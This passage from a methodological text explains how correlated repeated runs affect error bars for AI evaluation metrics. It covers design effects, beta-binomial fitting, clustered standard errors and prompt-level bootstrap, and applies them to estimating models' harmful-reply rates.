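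Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each, at a temperature of 0.3 for most models. An automatic judge marked each program as right or wrong. For the typical model, the pooled binomial interval was about 2.05 times too narrow for estimating performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for estimating performance on those 99. When they resampled whole problems to get intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

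The correlations in that study ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744 among the 14 models with consistent settings. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Unlimited repetition could narrow the interval for new problems by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Zhou and colleagues caution that these figures apply to one benchmark at one temperature, and that repetition would help more on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

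### Correlations in repeated runs of AI agents

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured the correlation for AI agents, which are models that search the web or use other tools over several steps. They used GAIA, a public test with 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES, a public test whose questions require facts from several documents. Most agents answered each question 64 times, and another model marked the answers right or wrong. The main comparison on GAIA was between GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search.

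| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ρ | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, eight model configurations had correlations between 0.496 and 0.735 between runs of the same question. The runs were scored for correct answers, so these figures can't stand in for correlations between violations. GPT-4o at level 3 is still a useful comparison, because success was rare and the correlation was almost the same as in the invented test. The 1,664 runs at that level had a design effect of about 20, so they carried about as much information as 83 independent runs.

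The paper gives the pooled binomial formula as its standard error for repeated runs, but its published intervals are much wider than the formula implies. For GPT-4o at level 1, the formula gives a margin of ±1.4 points, while the published margin is ±8.7 points. The design effect of about 36 accounts for nearly all the difference. A reader who copied the formula would get intervals about six times too narrow.

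The estimated correlation also depends on the number of runs. For GPT-4o at level 3, it was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean. A more specific cause is that they calculate between-question variance from the observed averages, which still contain sampling noise when there are few runs. Zhou and colleagues subtract that noise. Without this correction, correlations from two or three runs per prompt will be too high.

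Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of a consistent agent, and recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation also rises. This is doubtful, because the correlation also depends on how much the questions differ. On FRAMES, Qwen3-235B had a higher correlation than GPT-5 (0.617 against 0.496), yet its results varied more between runs on the same question (a within-question variance of about 0.105 against 0.089). The advice could be badly misleading for violations. A model that failed once in 1,000 tries on every prompt would have a correlation of zero, which counts as "poor reliability" on their scale, although two replies to the same prompt would get the same mark 99.8% of the time.

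Other repeated tests also gave sizeable correlations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when models name particular people in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 with 20 samples per prompt, so its 2,400 samples carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had model judges rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, which makes asking a judge again a weak check on its first answer.

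At temperature 0, the correlation ρ between runs of the same prompt can approach 1. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios, each run 30 times per model (6,750 runs in total). The runs for each scenario were nearly identical, and treating them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. This matches the design effect, which is 30 when ρ is 1 and shrinks the standard errors by its square root if ignored.

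### Independent trials and the bootstrap over prompts

The derivation above shares Broadwater's assumption that replies to a fixed prompt are independent trials, which is compatible with strong clustering across prompts. He warns that replies may be correlated and that intervals based on independence "may be optimistic". The causes he lists are shared model state, temporary effects in the system that serves the model, and rate limits. These could make replies correlated even if every prompt had the same failure probability, and they would add to the correlation from differences between prompts. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a broader list that includes shared users, conversation history and stored search results. He argues that 2,000 responses can hold much less information than 2,000 independent trials, but doesn't measure the difference.

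Broadwater's comparison of temperatures already accounts for differences between prompts, because he calculates the intervals with a bootstrap over prompts. This method repeatedly draws a new set of prompts from the original ones, with replacement, keeps each prompt's replies together, and recalculates the failure rate. A risky prompt may appear twice in one redraw and not at all in the next, so the spread of the results includes the chance variation in which prompts were tested.

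His projections for deployment have no such intervals. Using 9,000 replies to 90 prompts at temperature 0, he projects that Gemma would give 5,361 harmful replies per 100,000 queries. If the prompts were a random sample of users' queries, the standard error would be about 240 per 100,000 with no correlation between replies to the same prompt, and about 2,400 with a correlation of 1. In the second case, the 95% interval would run from roughly 700 to 10,000.

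Broadwater also finds that the estimates stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt and suggests that testers could stop there. This is reasonable advice about when to stop repeating a prompt, but the estimates approach the failure rate for only those 90 prompts.

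## The beta-binomial model

For a given number of prompts and samples, the standard error of a violation rate depends only on the violation rate and the intraclass correlation in the prompt population. Other questions depend on the full distribution of violation probabilities across prompts. For example, a developer who has taken 50 samples of each prompt may want to know how many prompts would produce at least one violation in 10,000 samples. The usual working assumption is that the violation probabilities follow a beta distribution.

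J. G. Skellam published the resulting model for counts, the beta-binomial, in 1948. It later became a common tool for litter experiments in toxicology. According to a National Academies review of methods for such experiments, Williams fitted it to data on birth defects in 1975, and Kupper and Haseman proposed a rival, the correlated binomial model, in 1978. The mathematics of the beta-binomial carries over directly to AI violations, with a prompt in place of a litter and a sample in place of a pup.

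### How the model works

A beta distribution describes a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape:

f(p) = p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

Here B(α, β), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The model assumes that each prompt's violation probability p_i is an independent draw from this distribution, and that the m samples from the prompt are then independent trials with probability p_i. For a known p_i, the number of violations is binomial. Averaging the binomial formula over all possible values of p_i only changes the powers of p and 1 − p, so the result is another beta function:

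Pr(Y = y) = C(m, y) × B(α + y, β + m − y) / B(α, β)

C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the m samples are violations.

The mean of the beta distribution is α/(α + β), which is the violation rate p. Its variance is p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1). Dividing that variance by p(1 − p) gives the intraclass correlation:

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The count for one prompt has mean mp and variance mp(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)ρ), so the design effect is the same as before. The beta-binomial model adds the assumption that the violation probabilities follow a beta distribution across prompts.

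The rate p and correlation ρ determine α and β. In the invented test, p is 0.006 and ρ is 0.296, so α + β = 1/ρ − 1 = 2.38. Multiplying this sum by p gives α = 0.0143, which leaves β = 2.37.

When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches 0. With α at 0.0143, about 89% of prompts have a violation probability below 1 in 10,000, and half have one below 1 in 10²¹, which no test could distinguish from zero. When β is above 1, the density falls to zero as p approaches 1. If α and β are both below 1, the density is U-shaped, which suits an AI model that almost always refuses some prompts and almost always complies with others.

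The model also gives the expected violation probability of a prompt after y violations in m samples, which is (α + y)/(α + β + m). In the invented test, a violation on the first sample raises this probability from 0.6% to 30%, the same as in the population with two kinds of prompt. After two violations in a row, it rises to 46% under the beta distribution but stays at 30% in the two-group population. The two models therefore give the same probabilities for the results of any two samples, but not for three or more.

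### Fitting the model to counts

The simplest way to estimate α and β is to match moments. The tester calculates the overall rate p̂ and the variance s² of the prompts' observed rates, y_i/m. Part of s² is sampling noise, and removing that part gives an estimate of the correlation:

ρ̂ = ( s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)) − 1/m ) / ( 1 − 1/m )

Suppose ten of the laboratory's 500 prompts produce exactly 15 violations in 50 samples and the rest produce none. Then p̂ is 0.006, s² is about 0.00177 and ρ̂ is 0.28. The true value is slightly higher because real counts would scatter around 15. If the counts happen to vary less than a binomial distribution predicts, ρ̂ is negative and no beta distribution matches it.

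Maximum likelihood uses the whole set of counts. It chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, by maximising

Σ log B(α + y_i, β + m_i − y_i) − K log B(α, β)

where the sum runs over the K prompts. No closed formula gives the answer, but a computer finds it quickly. The number of samples, m_i, can differ between prompts.

Fitting a beta distribution directly to the observed rates, rather than modelling the counts, overestimates the correlation when there are few samples per prompt. This method treats the observed rates as the true probabilities, so sampling noise raises the fitted correlation from ρ to about ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, where m is the number of samples per prompt. With five samples per prompt, a set of identical prompts would appear to have a correlation of 0.2, and the invented test would appear to have 0.44.

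Prompts with no violations cause a worse problem, because the logarithm of the beta density contains the logarithm of the observed rate, which is infinite when that rate is zero. In the invented test, 98% of prompts have no violations. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) examined a workaround that sorts the observed rates into bins. They drew 10,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 100 attempts at each. The binned fit put too much weight near zero, while maximum likelihood on the counts matched the true distribution better.

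### Quasi-binomial scaling

A tester who only wants a standard error for the violation rate doesn't need a beta distribution. Quasi-binomial scaling keeps the plain average as the estimate and multiplies the binomial variance by a factor estimated from the counts:

φ̂ = Σ (y_i − mp̂)² / ( (K − 1) × mp̂(1 − p̂) )

The factor compares the observed spread of the counts with the spread a binomial distribution would give. In the example with ten prompts at 15 violations each, φ̂ is 14.8, so the standard error is 0.049 × √14.8 = 0.19 percentage points, the same as in the earlier calculation. The method is based on quasi-likelihood, which Robert Wedderburn introduced in 1974 and which requires only a formula for how the variance depends on the mean.

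When every prompt has the same number of samples, φ̂ estimates the design effect. When the numbers differ, quasi-binomial scaling still inflates every prompt's variance by the same factor, but the beta-binomial factor, 1 + (m_i − 1)ρ, is larger for prompts with more samples. Quasi-binomial scaling also doesn't give probabilities for particular counts, so it can't predict how many prompts would fail in a longer test.

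### Predicting the results of more samples

Under the beta-binomial model, the chance that a random prompt produces no violation in k samples is

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

and the share of prompts with at least one violation is 1 minus this. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used the same idea to describe how often models solve coding and maths problems when they get repeated attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed that, for large k, the share of problems that remain unsolved falls in proportion to k^(−α). The lower tail of the distribution therefore controls long-run predictions. With the invented test's α of 0.0143, each tenfold increase in samples would turn up a violation in only about 3% of the prompts that were still clean.

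Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, checked such predictions on 159 harmful queries. They used 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge, and made 10,000 attempts per query in each. This gave them a close estimate of the share of queries that fail at least once within 1,000 attempts. They then drew 100 attempts per query at random, fitted α and β to the counts, and tried to predict that share. If S is the share that failed within the first n attempts, their preferred prediction for N attempts is

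1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

The formula takes its starting level from the data and only its slope from the fitted model. Its mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. These figures match the 12 results in the paper's main table, but the introduction gives an error of 1.25, and a summary of the same setting gives 1.8 for the formula and 9.4 for the baseline. The formula has a large advantage on any of these figures.

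The baseline estimates a query's probability of producing at least one violation in N attempts as 1 − (1 − y_i/n)^N, where y_i/n is the query's observed violation rate. A query with no violations in 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, so the baseline predicts that it will never produce one. In one combination, 88.0% of queries produced at least one violation within 1,000 attempts. The baseline predicted 65.4%, and the fitted model predicted 88.9%.

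The fitted parameters also give some rare evidence of how strongly violations cluster, implying intraclass correlations between 0.06 and 0.63 across the 12 combinations. The clusters are queries, not exact prompts, because the wording could change between attempts. In two combinations with the same model and judge, the fitted violation rates were 27% and 15% per attempt. The combination with the lower rate still produced at least one violation on 93% of queries within 1,000 attempts, compared with 75% for the other, because its fitted α was larger (0.37 against 0.16).

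Feng and colleagues tested the beta assumption with simulated data and chi-squared tests. Nine of the 12 fits passed at the 5% level, one was marginal and two failed. They attribute the poor fits to borderline test results or to too many queries with rates near 0 or 1. The marginal fit had the largest prediction error, 6.05 points, but the two failed fits were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points. A goodness-of-fit test therefore doesn't reliably show how well a model extrapolates. All 12 combinations also had far more violations from which to estimate α than ordinary safety tests do, since at least 72% of queries produced a violation within 1,000 attempts.

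Kazdan and colleagues made similar predictions for sets of programming problems, maths problems and harmful requests. Each set had roughly 100 to 200 problems, with 10,000 attempts at each problem. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales often predicted success rates above 100%, and the binned beta fit gave predictions that were too low for large numbers of attempts. The beta-binomial fit to the counts gave the most accurate predictions.

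Some of that improvement may come from how they chose samples. Their method gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, reasoning that hard problems determine the long-run curve. They found it difficult to separate this effect from that of the fitting method in their real data. The likelihood can handle such uneven sampling, but a pooled violation rate would come out much too low because the safest prompts would receive most of the samples.

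Even unlimited sampling of a fixed set of problems doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Kazdan and colleagues show that the fit converges to the beta distribution closest to the true probabilities, which may still have the wrong shape. Their 10,000 attempts per problem can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, so the method is untested in that range. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) uses the beta-binomial step to adjust another model's predictions for maths questions. The adjustment brought the predictions closer to the observed results, but the comparisons stopped at ten attempts per question.

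### The same mean and correlation, different tails

The invented test shows how much can depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. A beta distribution with α = 0.0143 and β = 2.37 has the same violation rate and correlation as the true population, in which only 2% of prompts are risky. The two therefore give the same standard error for any given number of prompts and samples, but they can differ in the share of prompts that violate at least once.

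| Samples per prompt | Two groups (true) | Beta matched to the rate and correlation | Beta fitted by maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.44% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 11.5% | 4.3% |

The matched beta distribution predicts more than twice the true share at 50 samples and almost six times the true share at 10,000. It has to spread its probability smoothly, so it includes many prompts with small but real risks that the true population lacks.

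The last column shows the maximum likelihood fit to counts in exactly the proportions that the two-group population implies. With α of about 0.0046 and β of about 1.02, the fit gets the share at 50 samples right but puts the violation rate at 0.44% instead of 0.6%. Under a beta distribution of this shape, many violating prompts have only one or two violations, so the average violating prompt has about 11 violations in 50 samples instead of 15. The plain average of the samples is correct whatever the distribution's shape, so it is the safer estimate of the violation rate.

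Feng and colleagues' method of starting from the observed share at 50 samples doesn't solve the problem either. With the matched α, their formula predicts that 9.1% of prompts will violate within 10,000 samples, because the slope still comes from the wrong shape.

The standard error of the violation rate depends on the averages of p_i and p_i², and two samples per prompt are enough to estimate both. The share of prompts that violate within k samples depends on the averages of all powers of p_i up to p_i^k. A test with m samples per prompt can estimate these averages only up to p_i^m. If k is larger than m, the higher averages have to be calculated from the assumed shape of the distribution of p_i.

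The data may contain little information about the tail. Suppose that another 10% of prompts in the invented population have a violation probability of 1 in 10,000. The violation rate would rise only from 0.600% to 0.601%. The laboratory would have about 50 such prompts, and there is a 78% chance that its 2,500 samples of them would contain no violation. The two populations would therefore usually look the same in a test with 50 samples per prompt. Yet the share of all prompts that produce a violation within 10,000 samples would rise from 2% to 8.3%.

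### Extra zeros and mixtures

A zero-inflated model loosens the assumption by giving a fraction π of prompts a violation probability of exactly zero, while the other prompts' probabilities follow a beta distribution. Feng and colleagues suggest this version for queries that an AI model can never answer harmfully, for instance because a filter blocks them. As the number of samples per prompt grows, the share of prompts with at least one violation approaches 1 under a plain beta distribution and 1 − π under the zero-inflated version.

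For the original two-group population, with π at 0.98 and the beta part concentrated around 0.3, this model correctly predicts that 2% of prompts will produce a violation within 10,000 samples. With the extra low-risk prompts added, it would probably still predict about 2%, although the true share is 8.3%. The plain beta distribution overestimates the share in the original population. Angell and colleagues found that the share of requests with a harmful reply kept rising up to 10,000 samples, which favours a long tail over a large block of true zeros, at least for the small models they tested.

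Another variant rescales the beta distribution to run from 0 to an upper limit below 1. Kazdan and colleagues worked out a usable likelihood for it but found that the extra parameter didn't improve predictions. A tester can also replace the beta with a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, which fits more easily into hierarchical models.

A mixture of several beta distributions can have separate peaks for prompts that rarely fail and prompts that often do. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of one to four components to 104 sets of results, each from one model on one maths or science test, with 80 attempts per question. They selected the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a closer fit and penalises extra parameters. A single beta distribution scored best in 95% of fits.

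This result is limited evidence about the true shape. All but four of the 104 sets had between 30 and 53 questions, and each extra component adds three parameters, so the criterion would select a second component only if the data strongly supported it. With five attempts per question, a count can take only six values, so there is little detail for a mixture to capture.

The predictions were still useful. Tironi and colleagues used five attempts per question to estimate performance over 60 attempts, measured both by success in every attempt and by success in at least one. Estimates based on the raw rates were off by an average of 13 to 15 points. The fitted model reduced the average error to between 5 and 7 points on the smaller tests and 1.4 points on tests with 3,600 questions. When the data already contained as many attempts as the prediction required, direct counting was more accurate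 than the model.

### Checking the fit

The quickest check is to compare how many prompts have each number of violations with how many the model predicts. In the invented test, about ten prompts would have violations, most of them between 8 and 22 each. The beta distribution matched to the rate and correlation predicts about 23 prompts with violations, about 15 of them with five or fewer. It would produce ten or fewer prompts with violations less than once in 500 tests.

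The maximum likelihood fit correctly predicts the number of violating prompts, so checking that number alone would miss the error. But like the other fit, it predicts that about half of those prompts will have five violations or fewer, when the laboratory would probably see no violating prompts with so few. The full table of counts shows the mismatch under either fit.

Checking the model against the observed counts tests it only over the range that the data cover. To test predictions about 10,000 samples, it helps to take many more samples from a random subset of the prompts and compare the results with the forecast. Feng and colleagues could measure their forecast errors only because they had 10,000 attempts per query.

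### When few prompts violate

In the invented test, nearly all the information about clustering comes from about ten prompts. The number of prompts that produce violations determines roughly one combination of α and β, and the rest must be estimated from how many violations each of those prompts produces. If only three of the 500 prompts produced violations, with 15 each, a 95% likelihood-based interval for the correlation would run from about 0.18 to 0.88, which corresponds to design effects from about 10 to 44. With ten such prompts, the interval would still run from about 0.29 to 0.74. If no prompt produces a violation, the counts can't separate α from β, and the tester needs a different kind of bound.

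Software may report much more certainty than this. The usual standard errors for α and β come from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak and assume that the estimates are roughly normal, which is a poor approximation when few prompts produce violations. Tironi and colleagues warn that mixtures with very small components can make the calculation numerically unstable, and that their intervals ignore uncertainty in the number of components. Their intervals for 60-attempt measures still averaged 25 to 30 points wide on a test with 30 questions and five attempts at each, compared with 2.7 points for one model on 3,600 questions.

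Additional samples from the same prompts soon add little precision. Feng and colleagues simulated 159 prompts with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and found that 50 samples per prompt gave almost the same precision as 1,000. The variance of the estimates, however, kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of prompts.

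## Standard errors that treat the prompt as the unit

A tester can also get a standard error without the beta distribution by averaging each prompt's samples and treating the averages as the data. The samples from one prompt can then be correlated in any way, and the tester only has to assume that the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest.

### Averaging within prompts

Let ȳ_i be the share of violations among the m samples from prompt i. The estimated violation rate p̂ is the average of the K shares, and its standard error is the ordinary one for K independent numbers:

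SE = √( Σ (ȳ_i − p̂)² / (K(K − 1)) )

The formula needs no separate term for the randomness of the replies, because that randomness already adds to the spread of the ȳ_i.

A toy test with six prompts and ten samples per prompt has nine violations in 60 samples, a rate of 0.15.

| Prompt | Violations | Average | Average minus 0.15 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
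| C | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| E | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| F | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |

The squares add up to 0.315. Dividing by 6 × 5 gives 0.0105, and the square root is 0.102, or 10.2 percentage points. The binomial formula for 60 samples gives 4.6 points, less than half as much.

### The clustered standard error

Social scientists get almost the same number from the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for language-model tests whose questions come in groups:

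SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

The SE under the root is the standard error that ignores the clusters, s_ic is the score of sample i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average score. The triple sum takes every pair of different samples in the same cluster, multiplies their differences from s̄, and adds up the products across all clusters.

In the toy test, a pair of violations contributes 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, a pair of clean replies contributes 0.02, and a mixed pair contributes −0.13. Matching pairs therefore raise the standard error, while mixed pairs lower it. Prompt A's pairs add up to 15.8, prompt B's to −0.1, and those of the four clean prompts to 8.1, for a total of 23.85. The squares of the 60 individual deviations, which make up the binomial part, add another 7.65. Dividing the sum of 31.5 by 60² gives a variance of 0.00875, and its square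 root is the clustered standard error, 9.4 points.

The values 9.4 and 10.2 differ by a small-sample factor. Within one prompt, the products of the deviations for all pairs of samples, including each sample with itself, add up to the square of the summed deviations, which is m²(ȳ_i − p̂)². Adding these squares over prompts and dividing by n² = K²m² gives Σ(ȳ_i − p̂)²/K². The formula for averages has K(K − 1) in the denominator instead of K², so its variance is larger by a factor of K/(K − 1). The increase is 20% with six prompts and 0.2% with 500.

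*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, describes three versions of the clustered variance. The most common one multiplies by a correction that, for a simple average, equals K/(K − 1), where K is the number of prompts. The other two adjust the deviations instead. When every prompt has the same number of samples, all three reduce to the formula for prompt averages.

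Miller used Anthropic models to measure how much the adjustment matters on three capability tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes all clusters in a test are the same size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
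| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is 3.05 times the unclustered one, a design effect of 9.3, so the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, clustering hardly changes the standard error. These clusters are passages and translations, not repeated samples, and the scores measure correct answers, so the ratios can't be assumed to hold for violations. The same formula applies to repeated samples, and Miller's objection to pooling them holds for the same reason. In the invented test with 500 prompts, the ratio of standard errors is 3.9.

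### Resampling whole prompts

The cluster bootstrap, which Broadwater used to compare temperatures, estimates the standard error by simulation instead of the formula. It resamples whole prompts a few thousand times and computes the violation rate each time. The standard deviation of these rates is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% interval.

For the toy test this gives 9.4 points, which is the clustered standard error without the small-sample factor. A bootstrap that draws 60 individual replies from the pool of 60 gives 4.6 points. It ignores which replies share a prompt, so it reproduces the binomial error with more computation. The library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters for this reason, and its documentation lists repeated answers to one question as a case that needs it.

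The job-search company Indeed tested several kinds of bootstrap on a simulated classifier that was right 70% of the time, with 2,000 simulated tests per setting. With 200 inputs and five runs of each, the 95% intervals performed as follows.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Intervals containing the true value | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 |
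| Inputs, then one run of each | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Inputs, after reducing each to its most common label | 0.0% | 8.9 |

Resampling the runs within each input as well counts the randomness of the replies twice, because the spread between the inputs' averages already contains it. This widened the interval substantially here because the correlation between runs was only 0.025. In the invented test, where the correlation is 0.296, it would widen the interval by only about 2%.

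Taking the most common label fails for another reason. It measures how often the majority vote is right or wrong, instead of how often a single run is. A classifier that is right 70% of the time on every input is right about 78% of the time by majority vote of three runs. With violations, majority voting lowers the measured rate instead. A prompt that fails 30% of the time almost never fails in a majority of 50 samples, so majority voting would reduce the laboratory's 0.6% to practically zero.

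Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Indeed's results support him. The normal interval computed from input averages contained the true value 94.7% of the time and was as wide as the bootstrap interval. Indeed still prefers the bootstrap because it works unchanged for more complicated measures.

### Choosing the cluster

Suppose a laboratory picks 100 harmful requests at random, has a model write five paraphrases of each, and collects ten replies to each paraphrase. It then has 5,000 replies to 500 prompts, which belong to 100 prompt families. The laboratory selected each family as a whole, so the family is the right cluster. Anthropic's rule is to cluster on "the unit of randomization".

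If samples from the same paraphrase have a correlation of 0.3, and samples from different paraphrases of one request have a correlation of 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.15 = 9.7. Clustering on the prompt captures only the first two terms, 3.7, and gives a standard error about 1.6 times too small. Clustering on the family captures everything, including the repeated samples, without any estimate of the two correlations. (A hierarchical model can estimate them separately; *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the simplest such model recovers the same within-cluster covariance as Miller's formula when its assumptions hold.)

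MacKinnon and colleagues warn that clustering too finely leads to serious false positives. The problem gets worse as the sample grows while the number of clusters stays the same, as happens when a tester keeps resampling the same prompts. Clustering too coarsely makes the variance estimate noisier and the intervals needlessly long. They discuss two rules of thumb, which are to cluster at the coarsest feasible level or at the level that gives the largest standard error. They consider the second more conservative when there are few clusters.

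Clustering on coarser groups is not always better, though. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the choice should depend on how the researcher drew the sample or assigned the treatment, and that correlation within groups is not by itself a reason to cluster. One reason to cluster is that the population contains clusters that the sample lacks. If a test deliberately covers all 12 of a laboratory's policy areas, no areas are missing, so the researcher doesn't need to cluster by area, even if copyright prompts resemble each other.

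Red-team tests often combine every request with every jailbreak template, a standard text wrapped around the request and intended to defeat the model's refusals. Prompts then resemble each other when they share a request or a template, and neither grouping contains the other. For two-way clustering, the tester adds the variance clustered by request to the variance clustered by template, then subtracts the variance clustered by request-template combination, which would otherwise count twice. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that the theory is less settled for two-way clustering than for one-way clustering.

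### Unequal numbers of samples

When some prompts have more samples than others, the pooled average can differ from the average of prompt averages. Suppose the tester in the toy example samples prompt A 40 more times and finds 24 more violations. The pooled rate rises from 15% to 33%, even though prompt A still fails 60% of the time and the other prompts have no new samples. The average of the six prompt averages stays at 15%. This average, which counts each prompt equally, is the usual definition of the violation rate, and the formula for prompt averages still gives its standard error.

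The clustered formula also works with unequal numbers of replies per prompt, but it gives the standard error of the pooled rate, so testers should first check that the pooled rate is what they want to estimate. A few missing replies make little difference. MacKinnon and colleagues expect reliable results from, say, 500 clusters of between 10 and 50 observations each, if nothing else is wrong. They worry much more about samples in which a few clusters are far larger than the rest.

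### Too few prompts

All these methods estimate the variance from differences between clusters, so they need enough clusters to work well. *GYROval* cites the economists Cameron and Miller (not the Miller above) for a usual minimum of about 50. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

The usual first correction is to multiply the standard error by a value from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 1.96. The multiplier is 2.01 for 50 prompts, 2.09 for 20 and 2.57 for six. For the toy test, the resulting interval runs from −11% to 41%. Its width reflects how little we can learn from six prompts, but it includes negative rates, which are impossible.

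MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, report that two other corrections can be much more reliable when clusters are few or very unequal. The jackknife leaves out each cluster in turn and calculates the variance from the changes in the estimate. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster and randomly flips the sign of its deviations. For an average with equal numbers of samples per prompt, the jackknife gives exactly the same result as the formula for prompt averages.

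The leave-one-out estimates are still worth reporting because they show that the toy test's result depends mostly on prompt A. Leaving out prompt A gives a violation rate of 6%, leaving out prompt B gives 12%, and leaving out any other single prompt gives 18%.

### Many prompts, few that violate

If only three of a test's 500 prompts produce violations, the estimate depends almost entirely on those three, even though 500 is far above the threshold of 50. The normal approximation requires that no small group of prompts dominates the total, and rare violations break this condition even when every prompt has the same number of samples.

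In the extreme case where a single prompt produces all the violations, the formula for prompt averages gives a standard error exactly equal to the estimated rate, whether the test has 50 prompts or 50,000. The 95% interval then runs from below zero to about three times the estimate. If no prompt produces a violation, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

The invented test, with about ten risky prompts out of 500, is a milder case. By a rough calculation, its 95% interval would contain the true rate about 93% of the time. About nine in ten of the misses happen when the laboratory draws too few risky prompts, so that the whole interval lies below the true rate. With five risky prompts, for instance, the laboratory would typically report a rate of 0.3% and an interval from 0.03% to 0.57%, which excludes the true rate of 0.6%. Drawing too few risky prompts lowers both the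 estimate and the standard error, so the model looks safer, and the result more precise, than it really is.

If only one prompt in 250 were risky, the same test would include about two risky prompts on average, and the interval would contain the true rate only about 84% of the time. Most of the misses would come from the 13% of tests that included no risky prompts.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found similar failures in simulations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model with a beta-binomial for each cluster reached the intended coverage, while the ordinary and clustered intervals did not. The Bayesian model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same model and prior. When the data came from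 other priors, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones.

Their simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Indeed's classifier was right 70% of the time. So neither simulation tests the case that matters most for safety, a violation rate well below 1% with strong clustering. The normal approximation should be less accurate there.

The cluster bootstrap doesn't fix the interval either, because it only resamples the observed prompts. With three violating prompts out of 500, about 5% of the redraws contain none of them, so the lower end of the 95% interval is zero, which the observed violations rule out. With no violating prompts, every redraw gives zero. The wild cluster bootstrap's random signs produce a symmetric distribution, so it can't reproduce the skew that rare violations cause. Exact and Bayesian bounds are better suited to these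 cases.

### What Inspect does by default

Because Inspect averages within prompts by default, a tester who runs 500 prompts 50 times will get the correct 0.19 points for the invented test. Some other settings change the result:

- Turning off the averaging step sends all 25,000 marks to the standard error function as separate observations, and the result falls to 0.049 points unless the tester also specifies the prompt as the cluster.
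- Replacing the mean with another way of combining runs changes the quantity itself. If a violation counts as 1, the maximum gives the share of prompts that violate at least once, 2% instead of 0.6%, and the most common value gives almost zero.
- The frequency function always counts every run, so anyone who calculates an error bar from its counts is back to the binomial formula.

Inspect clusters on prompt families only if the tester names the field that identifies the family. The example in UK AISI's manual clusters science questions by subject category. Clustering by subject would be hard to justify for a test that covers every subject of interest, and it would leave very few clusters.

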